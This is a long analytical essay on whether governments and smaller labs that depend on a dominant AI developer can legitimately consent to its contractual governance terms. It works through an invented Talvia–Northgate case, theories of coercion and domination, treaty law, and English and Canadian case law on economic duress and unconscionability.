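# Whether dependent labs and states can legitimately consent to a dominant AI developer's governance terms

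## The parties, the terms and what consent is meant to do

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most governments and other firms use those models, or the chips and data centres behind them, under rules the companies drafted. The rules cover what a customer may do with a model, what safety checks it must run, who may ask about its use and when the company may cut it off. A customer accepts them by signing a contract or clicking a button, often without a good alternative. Does that acceptance give the company a right to govern its customers, or does it show only that they needed the product? Philosophers and lawyers have written a great deal about bargains between unequal parties, but very little about those between AI companies and their customers.

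### The parties

A dominant developer is an AI company whose models or computing power another party needs and cannot readily replace. It need not be a monopolist, and in December 2026 no developer is, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete at the frontier. Dominance is a relation between the developer and another party, and it depends on that party's outside option, meaning the best thing it can do if it refuses the terms. A health ministry that has built its records system around one model may depend heavily on that model's developer, even though rivals sell something just as good, while a bank whose engineers can move its software to a rival model within a week does not depend on any one developer.

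Even a leading developer can be the weaker party. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in June 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later. OpenAI needed money and computing power, and Microsoft had both, so OpenAI was arguably the dependent party for a time. The two companies later dropped the exclusivity clause, and in April 2026 they announced at least their third revision of the contract since the start of 2025.

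A dependent party is one that would be much worse off if the developer withdrew. It may be a smaller lab, a host state or a compute-hosting country.

Smaller labs differ most in what they need. One builds its product on a larger company's model and needs access to that model. Another trains its own models and needs chips, or the capital to rent them. A third has a working product and needs the larger company's cloud platform to reach buyers.

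A host state is a state where a developer's services or staff operate and whose government or economy relies on them. It mainly needs the models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union. Each has to govern models from elsewhere, made "by companies it cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions mapped are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires a model developer to have its models evaluated. Where there is so little binding law, the developer's own terms may well be the most specific rules that apply to a local user.

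Poorer states are even more dependent. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access. These countries end up using models that companies trained mostly on other people's data, and those models become the standard whether or not they suit these countries.

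A compute-hosting country has data centres on its territory that train or run a developer's models. It needs chips, and usually the skill to assemble and run them. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed what five American companies sell to governments that want more control over AI. As of June 2026, they counted 25 countries where the chip designer Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its ready-made data centres. They also counted 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme of partnerships with governments, about half of which involve its data-centre venture, Stargate. Such deals give governments chips on their own soil, data that stays there and models adapted to the local language, but not ownership of OpenAI's models or the ability to inspect or modify them. Either the American government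 or the company can also disrupt supply. American export controls held up the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI itself chose to shelve Stargate UK.

These countries provide investment as well as receiving it. When OpenAI (2025) announced the programme, it offered help with data centres, a customised ChatGPT for citizens and a jointly financed start-up fund, and it expected partner countries to invest in the global Stargate project in return. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) also reports that participating countries help to fund the infrastructure. A country can contribute money, land and electricity and still be the dependent party, because it cannot get the chips and the models elsewhere. It can also be a host state, if its ministries and firms rely on the data centre's services.

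### The terms

Governance terms are the non-price terms that come with a model, chips or a partnership, covering use, safety, auditing, security, access and suspension. Developers publish standard contracts for business customers that include most kinds of governance term. Lawyers call these adhesion contracts, meaning that one side drafts the contract and the other can only accept or refuse it. A government with some bargaining power may get different terms, so the standard contracts are best read as what a developer asks for when nobody bargains.

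Usage rules limit what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits anyone from using its models to design weapons, to pick out content for a government to censor, or to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest. Most of these restrictions are minor for a private firm, but for a state they affect policing and defence, which states ordinarily regulate themselves. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain governments if, in its own judgment, the safeguards are adequate.

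Safety standards prescribe precautions. The same policy requires a qualified person with the authority to change a medical, legal or credit recommendation to review it before anyone relies on it. Users should follow local law where it conflicts with the policy.

Audit and security duties let the developer check on the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Data centres abroad come with heavier duties. In its May 2025 statement on security for country partnerships, OpenAI reserved the right to approve every person with access to its models and committed to evaluating risks before deploying each new model. Customers get less information in return. Under the services agreement that OpenAI used from May 2025 and replaced on 1 January 2026,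 a customer could ask once a year for a copy of an independent auditor's report, but that provision gave it no right to send its own auditor.

Exclusivity terms require one party to deal only with the other, as OpenAI's cloud contract with Microsoft once did. Bans on competition are a related kind of term. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement included a similar ban, with exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for tools that only sort or classify data and that the customer keeps to itself. Such a ban makes no difference to a hospital, but it may rule out the most useful thing a smaller lab could do with the model.

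The rights to suspend service and amend the terms determine how secure the rest of the agreement is. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the usage rules, that the law forbids the service, or that supplying it would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for resulting losses. Anthropic may also change the terms on its own with 30 days' notice, while a customer needs Anthropic's signature to change them.

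Anthropic and its customers also agree to read the terms "with neither party considered the drafter". Courts in many countries interpret ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it. The clause is meant to set that rule aside, even though Anthropic wrote the terms.

### Whose terms they are

Some terms in a developer's contract restate, in the developer's wording, rules made by its home government. Anthropic chose to forbid the training of competing models and could drop that ban at any time, but it cannot waive American sanctions law. The document that contains the ban also bars customers from giving access to people or countries where American law prohibits it. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI passed on American embargoes and lists of restricted parties in a similar clause.

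*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs such as chips, and the companies themselves. These powers are harder to separate in practice. When OpenAI described its security rules for foreign sites, it stressed that it was consulting the US agencies that oversee export controls, and Axios described the company as working with the US government to settle where its technology could go. An outsider can't easily tell whether a given rule about staff access began as company policy, an official request, or a guess about what officials would want.

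The distinction matters because the two kinds of term have different remedies. A customer that dislikes OpenAI's own rules can see whether Google's are better. If it objects to an American export rule, switching to another American company does not help, and Meinhardt and colleagues observe that the most viable rivals to these companies are American too. The distinction also matters because a country that signs with a developer has made no agreement with the developer's home government. Governments do sometimes deal with each other directly, as in the American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and in Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. In those cases, the question of consent is between states.

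### What consent does

Consent is an act of agreement that changes what the parties owe each other or may do to each other. A patient's consent permits a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault. A tenant who signs a lease takes on a duty to pay rent.

Contracts with developers work in both of these ways. A customer that accepts information requests permits the developer to ask about things the customer could otherwise have kept private. A customer that accepts the ban on competing models takes on a duty. Accepting the developer's right to amend the contract is a larger commitment, because it lets the developer create new duties later, and the customer cannot know when it signs what they will be. This looks much more like submission to a government than agreeing to a fixed rule does, which is why arguments about political authority bear on what would otherwise be a topic in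 commercial law.

Acquiescence is weaker than consent. A party acquiesces when it tolerates something and does nothing intended to change its rights. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI treated a customer's continued use of the service after an update as acceptance of the update. Suppose a ministry objects to an update that takes effect in one month but needs six months to move its systems. It would be treated as having accepted the update, although it only acquiesced because it could not leave in time. Customers that had signed an order form with OpenAI were better protected, because later updates mostly did not apply to the form they had agreed to. The exceptions were changes required by law and terms for new features.

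Some philosophers would still call the ministry's conduct consent. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) distinguishes explicit consent from tacit and hypothetical consent. A person gives tacit consent, which the paper traces to John Locke, through conduct such as obedience. Hypothetical consent, which it associates with John Rawls, depends on whether reasonable people would agree to the rules under impartial conditions. Because nobody performs any act, hypothetical consent cannot create a duty the way a signature does, and it is better understood as a test of whether the rules are any good. The paper discusses citizens whose own governments use AI, so applying its categories to a state that signs with a foreign company goes beyond what it argues.

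Legitimacy is the right to set and apply rules. It differs from legality, and Chesterman gives the standard example of some international lawyers' defence of NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate". Russia later borrowed their arguments for Crimea, which shows how easily people claim legitimacy once they have set the law aside. Conversely, a contract may be valid under California law without settling whether a company should decide how another country's police may use software.

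Legitimacy also differs from acceptance, which is a fact about how people behave or what they believe. People may obey a rule-maker out of habit or need, or sincerely but mistakenly believe in its authority. Chung and Schiff define legitimacy more broadly, counting legality, shared belief and consent as three parts of it. That suits their purpose, but it would mean that any valid signature makes the terms somewhat more legitimate. This report can't assume that, because the dispute is over whether a signature has that effect when the signer badly needed the deal.

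### A running example

The following case is invented. Its outline comes from OpenAI for Countries and its clauses from the standard contracts above, so its terms are probably harsher than those a government with good lawyers would accept.

Talvia is a middle-income country with cheap electricity and no frontier developer. Northgate is a foreign AI company. Talvia provides land, power and part of the money for a data centre, which Northgate builds and runs. In return Talvia receives a fifth of the computing power for its hospitals, universities and ministries, and all of them run Northgate's models on it. Northgate drafted the contract, and Talvia accepted four governance terms:

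1. Northgate's usage policy applies to every Talvian user, public bodies included.
2. Northgate may audit the site, the staff who work there and the records of how Talvia uses its share.
3. Northgate may suspend the service if it reasonably believes that a user has broken the terms.
4. Northgate may amend the terms alone, on 30 days' notice.

Northgate's home government granted the export licence for the chips on the condition that certain foreign nationals be barred from the site. Northgate did not write that condition and cannot lift it.

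In the second year, Northgate amends its usage policy to forbid police forces from using its models to track people. Talvia's border police continue to do so, and Northgate suspends the interior ministry's account. The ministry protests that no Talvian law forbids what the police were doing. Northgate replies that Talvia signed the contract, and Talvia's government answers that it signed because it had no other way to get the chips.

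## The view that agreement without force or fraud is enough

Northgate's answer to the interior ministry draws on an old position in law and philosophy. It holds that an agreement binds a competent party that was not forced or deceived into it, however badly that party needed the deal. Thomas Hobbes went further and thought that even "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least when someone makes them to stay alive and no sovereign forbids them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts. Modern defenders of the position do not treat agreements obtained by force or fraud as binding, but they agree with Hobbes that a needy or frightened person can still make a real choice. On their view, Talvia gave Northgate the right to apply its usage policy to the border police, even though Talvia signed because it had no other source of chips.

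### Why a hard bargain might still bind

Talvia's government knows more than any outsider about its hospitals, its spare electricity and what it would do without the data centre. If it decides that a fifth of the computing power is worth accepting an audit clause, anyone who wants to overrule it has to explain what it got wrong. Officials do misjudge deals, but officials in rich countries misjudge them too, and nobody concludes that those countries cannot consent.

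A hard bargain can also benefit both sides. Suppose the data centre would be worth $1 billion to Talvia on generous terms, but only $100 million on the terms Northgate insists on. Northgate keeps most of the gain, but Talvia is still $100 million better off than with no deal, and a court that cancelled the contract would take that away. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepted that such a deal can be unfair even though both sides agree to it and gain from it. But he doubted that unfairness alone justifies forbidding it, since a ban may leave the exploited party worse off than the exploitation would.

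State sovereignty provides a further argument for this view. The preamble to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty on how states make treaties, lists free consent among the principles that states universally recognise. On commercial contracts, Debevoise's *Supreme Court Allows Ukraine to Defend Claim Under Eurobonds* (2023) reports a British ruling that any state the British government recognises has full capacity to make contracts under English law. That capacity does not depend on the state's wealth.

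Saying that Talvia was too dependent to consent insults it by treating it like a child, whose signature nobody has to honour. It could also be expensive. If a government could escape any contract it had signed in desperation, few suppliers would deal with a desperate government except for cash in advance.

But being competent to consent doesn't guarantee that one's consent is valid. Nobody insults a competent adult who has been robbed by saying that the robber's threat invalidated any agreement to hand over the wallet. Likewise, Talvia can be fully capable of consenting and still have grounds to say that Northgate's pressure invalidated its consent on a particular occasion. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs to explain which kinds of pressure invalidate consent.

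### Threats, offers and baselines

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes that most philosophers who have tried to explain coercion follow Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On Nozick's account, one person coerces another by announcing a consequence for doing something. The second person has to believe the announcement, find the act less attractive because of it, and refrain at least partly for that reason.

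Those conditions do not separate robbery from trade, because a seller also announces an unwelcome consequence for anyone who does not pay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. To tell them apart, we need a baseline for judging whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. We then compare that baseline with the outcome the recipient likes less. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so the robber makes a threat. A travel agent makes an offer, because a customer who refuses has no holiday, as before. Most philosophers in this tradition hold that threats coerce and offers do not.

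Nozick's test extends easily to Talvia, although he was not writing about AI. If Talvia had refused Northgate's contract, it would have been exactly where it was before, with its land and electricity but no data centre. Northgate therefore made an offer. It would still have been an offer even if Talvia desperately needed the chips, because Northgate neither caused that need nor proposed to make it worse.

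The test is harder to apply when people disagree about the baseline. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and we may expect something either because it usually happens or because it ought to. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer against a historical baseline (what usually happens), since refusing brings only the usual beating, but a threat against a moral baseline (how people ought to treat each other). The owner plainly coerces the slave, so the historical baseline cannot be right in every case. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used whichever one the recipient would prefer.

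Wertheimer's earlier book, *Coercion* (1987), defines coercion relative to a moral baseline, which is how well off the recipient of a proposal ought to be. A proposal is coercive if the proposer threatens to leave the recipient below that baseline, usually by violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. Dependence bears mainly on the second condition. A dependent party may have no reasonable choice except to accept, but on this account it is not coerced unless the other side also threatens to wrong it.

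The two baselines give different answers in Talvia's second year. By then its hospitals and ministries run on Northgate's models, so the historical baseline is a working service. Judged against that baseline, Northgate makes a threat if it warns that it will suspend any ministry that breaks the new policing rule. The warning is not a threat on a moral baseline set by the contract, because Talvia agreed that Northgate could amend its policy and suspend users who broke it, and so never had a right to the service on any other terms. A defender of Northgate could add the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example, retold in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), of a merchant who raises prices. The merchant leaves customers worse off than before, but has only made them a worse offer.

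This defence treats the contract as the source of everyone's rights, so it is only as good as the original agreement. People can also judge the terms against other moral baselines. Someone who thinks no foreign company may penalise a state for how it lawfully polices its own border would still see a threat. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that some philosophers would set the baseline partly by what does the most good, not by prior rights alone. If Northgate could supply Talvia's hospitals at little cost, even its original proposal might, on that baseline, be a threat to withhold something it ought to provide.

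So the distinction between threats and offers does not settle whether Talvia consented freely. It turns the dispute into one about what Northgate owed Talvia before they signed. People who think the absence of force and fraud is enough assume that Northgate owed Talvia very little.

### Force and economic pressure in treaty law

The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states, so it would not apply to Talvia's contract with Northgate. It would apply if Northgate's home government had put its ban on certain foreign nationals into a treaty with Talvia. Under article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone coerced its representative into giving it, for example by threatening a negotiator's family. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. A separate article lets a state invoke another negotiating state's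 fraud to invalidate its own consent. The United States has never ratified the convention, but according to the legal website Just Security, article 52 also reflects customary law.

Bothe (1967), in *Comments on Arts. 49 and 70 of the ILC's 1966 Draft Articles*, presented the draft of article 52 as a consequence of the ban on force, and compared it with domestic legal systems in which only the community may use force. On that reasoning, a treaty is void because one side used forbidden means, regardless of how much choice the other side had. The threat of a ruinous trade embargo may leave a small state with less choice than the threat of a border skirmish, but only the threat of a skirmish would void a treaty.

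Many governments thought this too narrow. At the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which drafted the convention, nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed to define force so that it included economic and political pressure. Opponents objected that the wording was vague and would put a great many treaties in doubt, and the sponsors did not press the proposal to a vote. As a compromise, the delegates adopted the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemned such pressure and said that states must have "complete freedom" in concluding treaties. The declaration is not binding, so a state that signed a treaty under economic pressure can cite it to show that the pressure was wrong, but not to escape the treaty.

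Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics* describes recent American trade agreements as the product of tariff threats and control over supply-chain chokepoints, and notes that lawyers read article 52 narrowly. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) adds that such agreements can also determine which side is still able to challenge later measures at the World Trade Organization. If Northgate's home government threatened to withhold chips until Talvia signed a treaty, it would be applying similar economic pressure, and the treaty would probably still be valid.

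The case is harder when one state uses force and another benefits. Just Security discusses whether article 52 could apply to a minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine, given that Russia's invasion created much of Ukraine's need. Article 52 does not specify who must have used the force.

### Economic duress between companies

Talvia's contract with Northgate is subject to some country's contract law, and a smaller lab's would be too. English judges have addressed dependent parties unusually directly in a line of cases on economic duress, a doctrine that lets a party cancel a contract it made under illegitimate economic pressure.

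The leading early case began in July 1978, when a Liberian company's tanker, the *Universe Sentinel*, docked at Milford Haven in Wales. The International Transport Workers' Federation was campaigning against low pay on ships sailing under flags of convenience, and tugboat crews who supported it kept the tanker in port for eleven days. The owners paid $80,000 and signed the federation's agreements, then sued to get money back. A payment of $6,480 to a welfare fund was still in dispute when the case reached the House of Lords, then the highest court, as *Universe Tankships Inc. of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation (Marine)* (1982).

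The owners won by three votes to two. The majority found that the welfare payment had nothing to do with the crew's terms of employment, so the legal protection for trade disputes did not cover the demand. Lord Diplock explained that duress does not depend on whether the victim understood the contract. The owners knew what they were signing, but they could take back their consent because the federation had obtained it by pressure "which the law does not regard as legitimate". On this reasoning, the court has to judge the stronger party's conduct as well as the weaker party's state of mind.

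In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1993), the Court of Appeal considered when pressure is illegitimate if everything the stronger party threatens to do is lawful. The UK Supreme Court later examined the case at length in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Gallaher was the only English distributor of several popular cigarette brands. It delivered a consignment to the wrong CTN warehouse, and thieves took the cigarettes before it could move them. Gallaher wrongly believed that CTN had to bear the loss. It demanded £17,000 and threatened to stop giving CTN credit on future orders, so CTN paid and later sued.

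Gallaher kept the money, even though it knew by then that CTN had never owed it. Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that Gallaher could refuse credit for any reason, that controlling monopolies was Parliament's job, and that Gallaher had made its demand honestly. He did not rule out that a lawful threat could amount to duress, but he expected such cases to be rare between companies.

### The airline and the travel agency

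Times Travel was a small family-owned agency in Birmingham that sold almost only tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline with direct flights between the UK and Pakistan. The airline could end the agency's contract with about a month's notice. By 2012, many of the airline's agents had sued, or threatened to sue, over unpaid commission.

On 14 September 2012 the airline gave notice to all its British agents and offered them new contracts. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, as its contract allowed. The cut would have put the agency out of business if it had lasted much longer. On 24 September Times Travel signed a new contract in which it gave up its claims for past commission. Earlier that month the airline had refused to let one of the agency's two directors take a draft away to read, discuss with his son and show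 to a lawyer.

The agency had given up a claim to a basic commission of 9 percent, worth about £1.2 million before interest, although some income already received counted against that sum. The trial judge found that the airline did owe this commission but had genuinely believed that it did not. On a smaller claim of about £57,000, the airline had no real defence, and the judge did not find that it had acted in either good or bad faith.

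A party that pleads economic duress must prove that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused the party to sign, and that the party had no reasonable alternative. The airline did not dispute the last two points. The case therefore comes very close to the question about dependent parties, which is whether a contract stands when one side applies only lawful pressure and the other has nowhere else to go. The trial judge held that Times Travel could cancel it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and all five judges of the UK Supreme Court upheld the contract.

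Lord Hodge, writing for four of the justices, started from the fact that English law has no doctrine of unequal bargaining power and no general duty to negotiate in good faith. A monopoly supplier may therefore demand onerous terms as a condition of dealing at all. English courts had found duress by lawful threats in only two kinds of case. In some, a person exploited knowledge of a crime, for example by threatening to have the victim's relative prosecuted. In others, a party that faced a legal claim used reprehensible means to trap the claimant into dropping it. In *Borrelli v Ting*, for example, the former head of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to obstruct its liquidators until they promised not to sue him. Lord Hodge thought that cutting a ticket allocation was hard-nosed but fell well short of such conduct.

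Lord Burrows agreed with the result but would have set a different rule. He would let a party cancel its waiver of a claim if the other side had deliberately created or increased the first party's vulnerability and had demanded the waiver in bad faith, meaning without genuinely believing it had a defence to the claim. The airline had increased Times Travel's vulnerability by cutting its tickets, so in his view the agency lost only because it had not proved bad faith.

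Lord Hodge replied that even bad faith would not have been enough. Everyone accepts that a company may demand money before signing a contract, and he saw no difference in principle between that and demanding a waiver. Lord Burrows disagreed because a company that makes a customer give up a debt it knows it owes is dishonestly removing an existing right. When a company is only negotiating a new contract, there is no existing debt for it to be dishonest about.

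Their disagreement would matter to Talvia if Northgate already owed it something. Suppose an outage entitles Talvia to compensation, and Northgate knows this. Northgate cuts Talvia's share of computing power, as the contract permits, and offers to restore it if Talvia drops the claim. If Talvia agreed and had no reasonable alternative, Lord Burrows would let it cancel the waiver, while Lord Hodge probably would not. Neither approach would help Talvia escape the four governance terms it originally accepted, because Northgate owed it nothing at the time.

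Ukraine has since pleaded duress in the same court over $3 billion it borrowed from Russia in 2013 through bonds under English law. Scottish Legal News' *Ukraine wins UK Supreme Court case* reports Ukraine's claim that it borrowed the money after massive Russian pressure not to sign an association agreement with the European Union. According to UKSC Blog's *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the majority considered trade sanctions and embargoes normal aspects of statecraft, and so not inherently illegitimate. Linklaters' *Ukraine’s defence of duress exerted by Russia to go to trial* adds that it made no difference whether the trade restrictions broke treaties between the two countries, because the judges were applying English standards of duress. They allowed only the claim about threats of force to go to trial. The result under English contract law was thus close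 to that under article 52.

### Whether lawful pressure can be wrongful

Giving so much weight to a threat's lawfulness may seem strange, because a threat to do something lawful can still be wrong. A blackmailer who threatens to report a real crime unless the criminal pays is threatening something lawful, and perhaps even admirable, but the demand for money makes the threat wrong. Lord Burrows used this example to argue that English law should recognise duress by lawful threats at all, since it would be odd for criminal law to punish such threats while contract law ignored them. A critic could similarly argue that Northgate is entitled to switch off a ministry's account but has no right to use that power to direct a country's police.

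Defenders of the narrow rule reply that people who make contracts need to know which ones will last. Nearly every negotiation involves a threat to walk away. In the New Zealand case *Dold v Murphy*, a man who owned 6.2 percent of a tourism company refused to join a sale worth 112 million Australian dollars unless his two partners each paid him 2 million more. The court called this opportunistic and let him keep the money. If judges cancelled contracts whenever the pressure seemed unfair, Northgate might hesitate to build in any country where a new government could challenge a contract by arguing that the previous one had bargained from weakness. Much of the burden of that uncertainty would then fall on dependent countries, through higher prices and fewer offers.

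I find this persuasive as an argument against an open-ended test of fairness, but it does not clearly favour the narrowest rule.

Lord Hodge's test was whether conduct was reprehensible or unconscionable. Lord Burrows thought it more predictable to ask whether a company believed it had a defence. American law goes further than either judge. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, treats a threat as improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract, and American companies still do business under that rule. The rule might protect Talvia against an amendment or suspension made in bad faith, but not against the terms it first accepted.

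The English judges were also deciding only when a court should enforce a contract, not whether its terms are legitimate. Lord Hodge quoted the legal scholar Jack Beatson, who conceded that the common law's approach leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked" but thought that judges generally should not be the ones to check it.

The judges' restraint was reasonable partly because Parliament can regulate monopolies and protect small firms. No legislature has comparable authority over both Northgate and Talvia. Talvia's parliament can pass a law, but Northgate may withdraw rather than obey it, and the legislature in Northgate's home country answers to other voters. The case for leaving hard bargains to legislators is much weaker where no legislature can effectively regulate them.

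## The view that agreement given under dependence does not legitimate the terms

When no legislature can regulate a bargain, its justification has to come mostly from the weaker side's consent. Talvia's government denies that its own consent can justify the terms it signed, because it had no other way to get the chips. Philosophers, judges and diplomats have made versions of this argument, but they disagree about why dependence undermines consent. Some point to what the weaker side would have lost by refusing, and others to the power the stronger side holds once the weaker side has signed.

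### Hume's ship

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) attacked the theory that governments rule by their subjects' consent. Hardly anyone has ever promised to obey a government, so defenders of the theory argued that people consent tacitly by staying in a country they could leave. Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has a free choice to leave. He compared this to saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

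If leaving a ship would kill a man, we can't tell from his staying aboard whether he accepts the captain's authority. Hume thought we could infer consent from conduct only if a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. His best example of such consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

When Talvia signed, it was much more like the foreigner than the sleeping passenger, because it had read the four terms and could have gone on without a data centre. By the second year it is more like the passenger. Its hospitals now run on Northgate's models, so its continued use of them is weak evidence that it accepts the new policing rule. Some host states may never have had the choice Talvia had when it signed. If officials in a dozen ministries each start using a foreign model to save time, the government may come to depend on it before anyone has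 decided that it should.

The captain could still have authority even if Hume's argument is right. Someone has to steer, and a passenger who grabs the wheel endangers everybody, whether or not he agreed to come. Similarly, Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought that it had very seldom existed and that governments must therefore have some other foundation as well. A critic who borrows his argument can show that Talvia's continued use is not consent, but Northgate's terms might still be legitimate for another reason.

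### Domination

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) focuses on the power one party has over another, however it arose. On his account, you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody can arbitrarily interfere in it, meaning intentionally and without your permission or control. Someone might interfere by removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving you about it. You are dominated if someone has this power over you, even if they never use it.

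Pettit's example is a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well from one another. They are still dominated, because their good treatment depends on the goodwill of rulers who could withdraw it. To be free, they would have to be safe from interference even if the rulers turned hostile. His rough test for individuals is whether they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The article, which reworks his earlier writing on international institutions, extends the ideal to whole peoples, arguing that no other state, international agency or multinational corporation should dominate them.

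Pettit's account fits Talvia closely, though he was not writing about AI contracts. Even if Northgate never suspends anybody, its third term lets it cut off the interior ministry's access if it reasonably believes that a user has broken the rules. That condition is a weak limit on its power, because the fourth term lets Northgate rewrite the rules on 30 days' notice. Talvian officials who know this have reason to consider what Northgate would dislike before they draft a policing law, and an outsider would see no interference. Northgate's home government has a separate power over Talvia through the export licence. Talvia could persuade Northgate to give up its right to amend the terms and still be at the mercy of a government with which it had signed nothing.

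A signature does not remove this kind of power, since people can consent to being subject to it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers several theories that base a state's legitimacy on the will of the people it governs. He argues that those people escape domination only if they control the state. If we extend that argument to Talvia, its signature matters less than whether it has a say in what Northgate does next. A veto over amendments would give Talvia some control, as would an independent arbitrator who had to approve each suspension.

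Domination comes in degrees, and on Pettit's account it is most complete when someone can interfere without loss or opposition. This responds to the objection that every supplier can stop supplying, yet nobody thinks a baker dominates the neighbourhood. A baker who turns customers away loses them to the bakery next door. Northgate would also lose revenue by suspending Talvia, and Talvia could retaliate by cutting off the electricity. How far Northgate dominates Talvia therefore depends on which of them could better withstand a break in relations.

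A harder objection is that Northgate does not interfere with Talvia by ceasing to help it. This raises the dispute about baselines again, because stopping a service removes one of Talvia's options only if Talvia was entitled to rely on that service.

It is also unclear who is entitled to complain. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes Pettit's view that only states representing their people have a valid claim not to be dominated by outsiders. If Pettit is right and Talvia is a dictatorship, its government cannot use this argument on its own behalf, even though Northgate's power over ordinary Talvians is just as great.

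### Contracts that nobody can negotiate

In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler made a similar complaint about private companies. He observed that customers often cannot shop around for better terms, either because the company that wrote the contract has a monopoly or because all its competitors use the same clauses. The second possibility matters for AI, where no developer has a monopoly. A small lab that dislikes Anthropic's ban on training competing models would have found a similar ban in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

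Kessler thought that freedom of contract let companies legislate for their customers through standard contracts, and he feared a new kind of feudalism. He would have kept these contracts, which make mass business cheaper, but he wanted judges to stop treating them like negotiated bargains and to protect what the weaker party could reasonably expect.

In some of these cases, the doctrine of unconscionability lets judges refuse to enforce an unfair agreement that resulted from one side's weakness. English and Canadian courts have differed over how far a general principle of this kind should go.

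The best-known English attempt to state such a principle concerned Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer whose only asset was a farmhouse worth about £10,000. His son's company owed money to Lloyds Bank. Earlier, the bank had left its forms with Bundy overnight, and his solicitor had told him that £5,000 was the most he could afford to risk. In December 1969 a new assistant manager brought forms already filled in, and Bundy signed them on the spot. They raised the bank's claim on his house to £11,000. The company gained only a short respite before it stopped trading in May 1970, and the bank later insisted on selling the house.

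In *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), all three judges of the England and Wales Court of Appeal ruled for Bundy. Lord Denning claimed that a single principle, which he called "inequality of bargaining power", explained several older kinds of case. He required much more than inequality. The weaker party had to have made a very bad bargain without independent advice, while need, ignorance or infirmity gravely impaired its bargaining power. There also had to be undue pressure or influence, although the stronger party need not have done anything wrong. Lord Denning gave the example of a homeless man who agrees to a high rent just to get a roof over his head, and said that this contract would stand.

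The other two judges relied on a narrower ground. Bundy had trusted the bank to advise him, so the bank had a duty to make sure he got independent advice, and it had not done so. In *National Westminster Bank Plc v Morgan* (1985), the House of Lords rejected Lord Denning's general principle and emphasised that the majority had decided *Bundy* on its very special facts.

Talvia would probably lose under either approach. It had lawyers, it received something valuable, and it had no reason to think Northgate was looking after its interests. A ministry that had relied on Northgate's engineers to tell it what to buy would have a somewhat better case.

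Canadian law is more generous. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app, which required him to accept Uber's standard contract. The contract sent every dispute to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands, with up-front fees of US$14,500, most of his annual income. In 2017 he began a class action in Ontario, arguing that Uber had violated employment law. Uber asked the court to halt the case because he had agreed to arbitrate.

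In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Uber by eight votes to one. Seven of the judges found the arbitration clause unconscionable. Their test requires both an inequality of bargaining power, which exists when one party cannot adequately protect its own interests in making the contract, and an improvident bargain, which unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. Heller met the first requirement because he could not negotiate the contract and could not be expected to understand what the clause would cost him. He met the second because the arbitration fees were out of proportion to any award he was likely to win.

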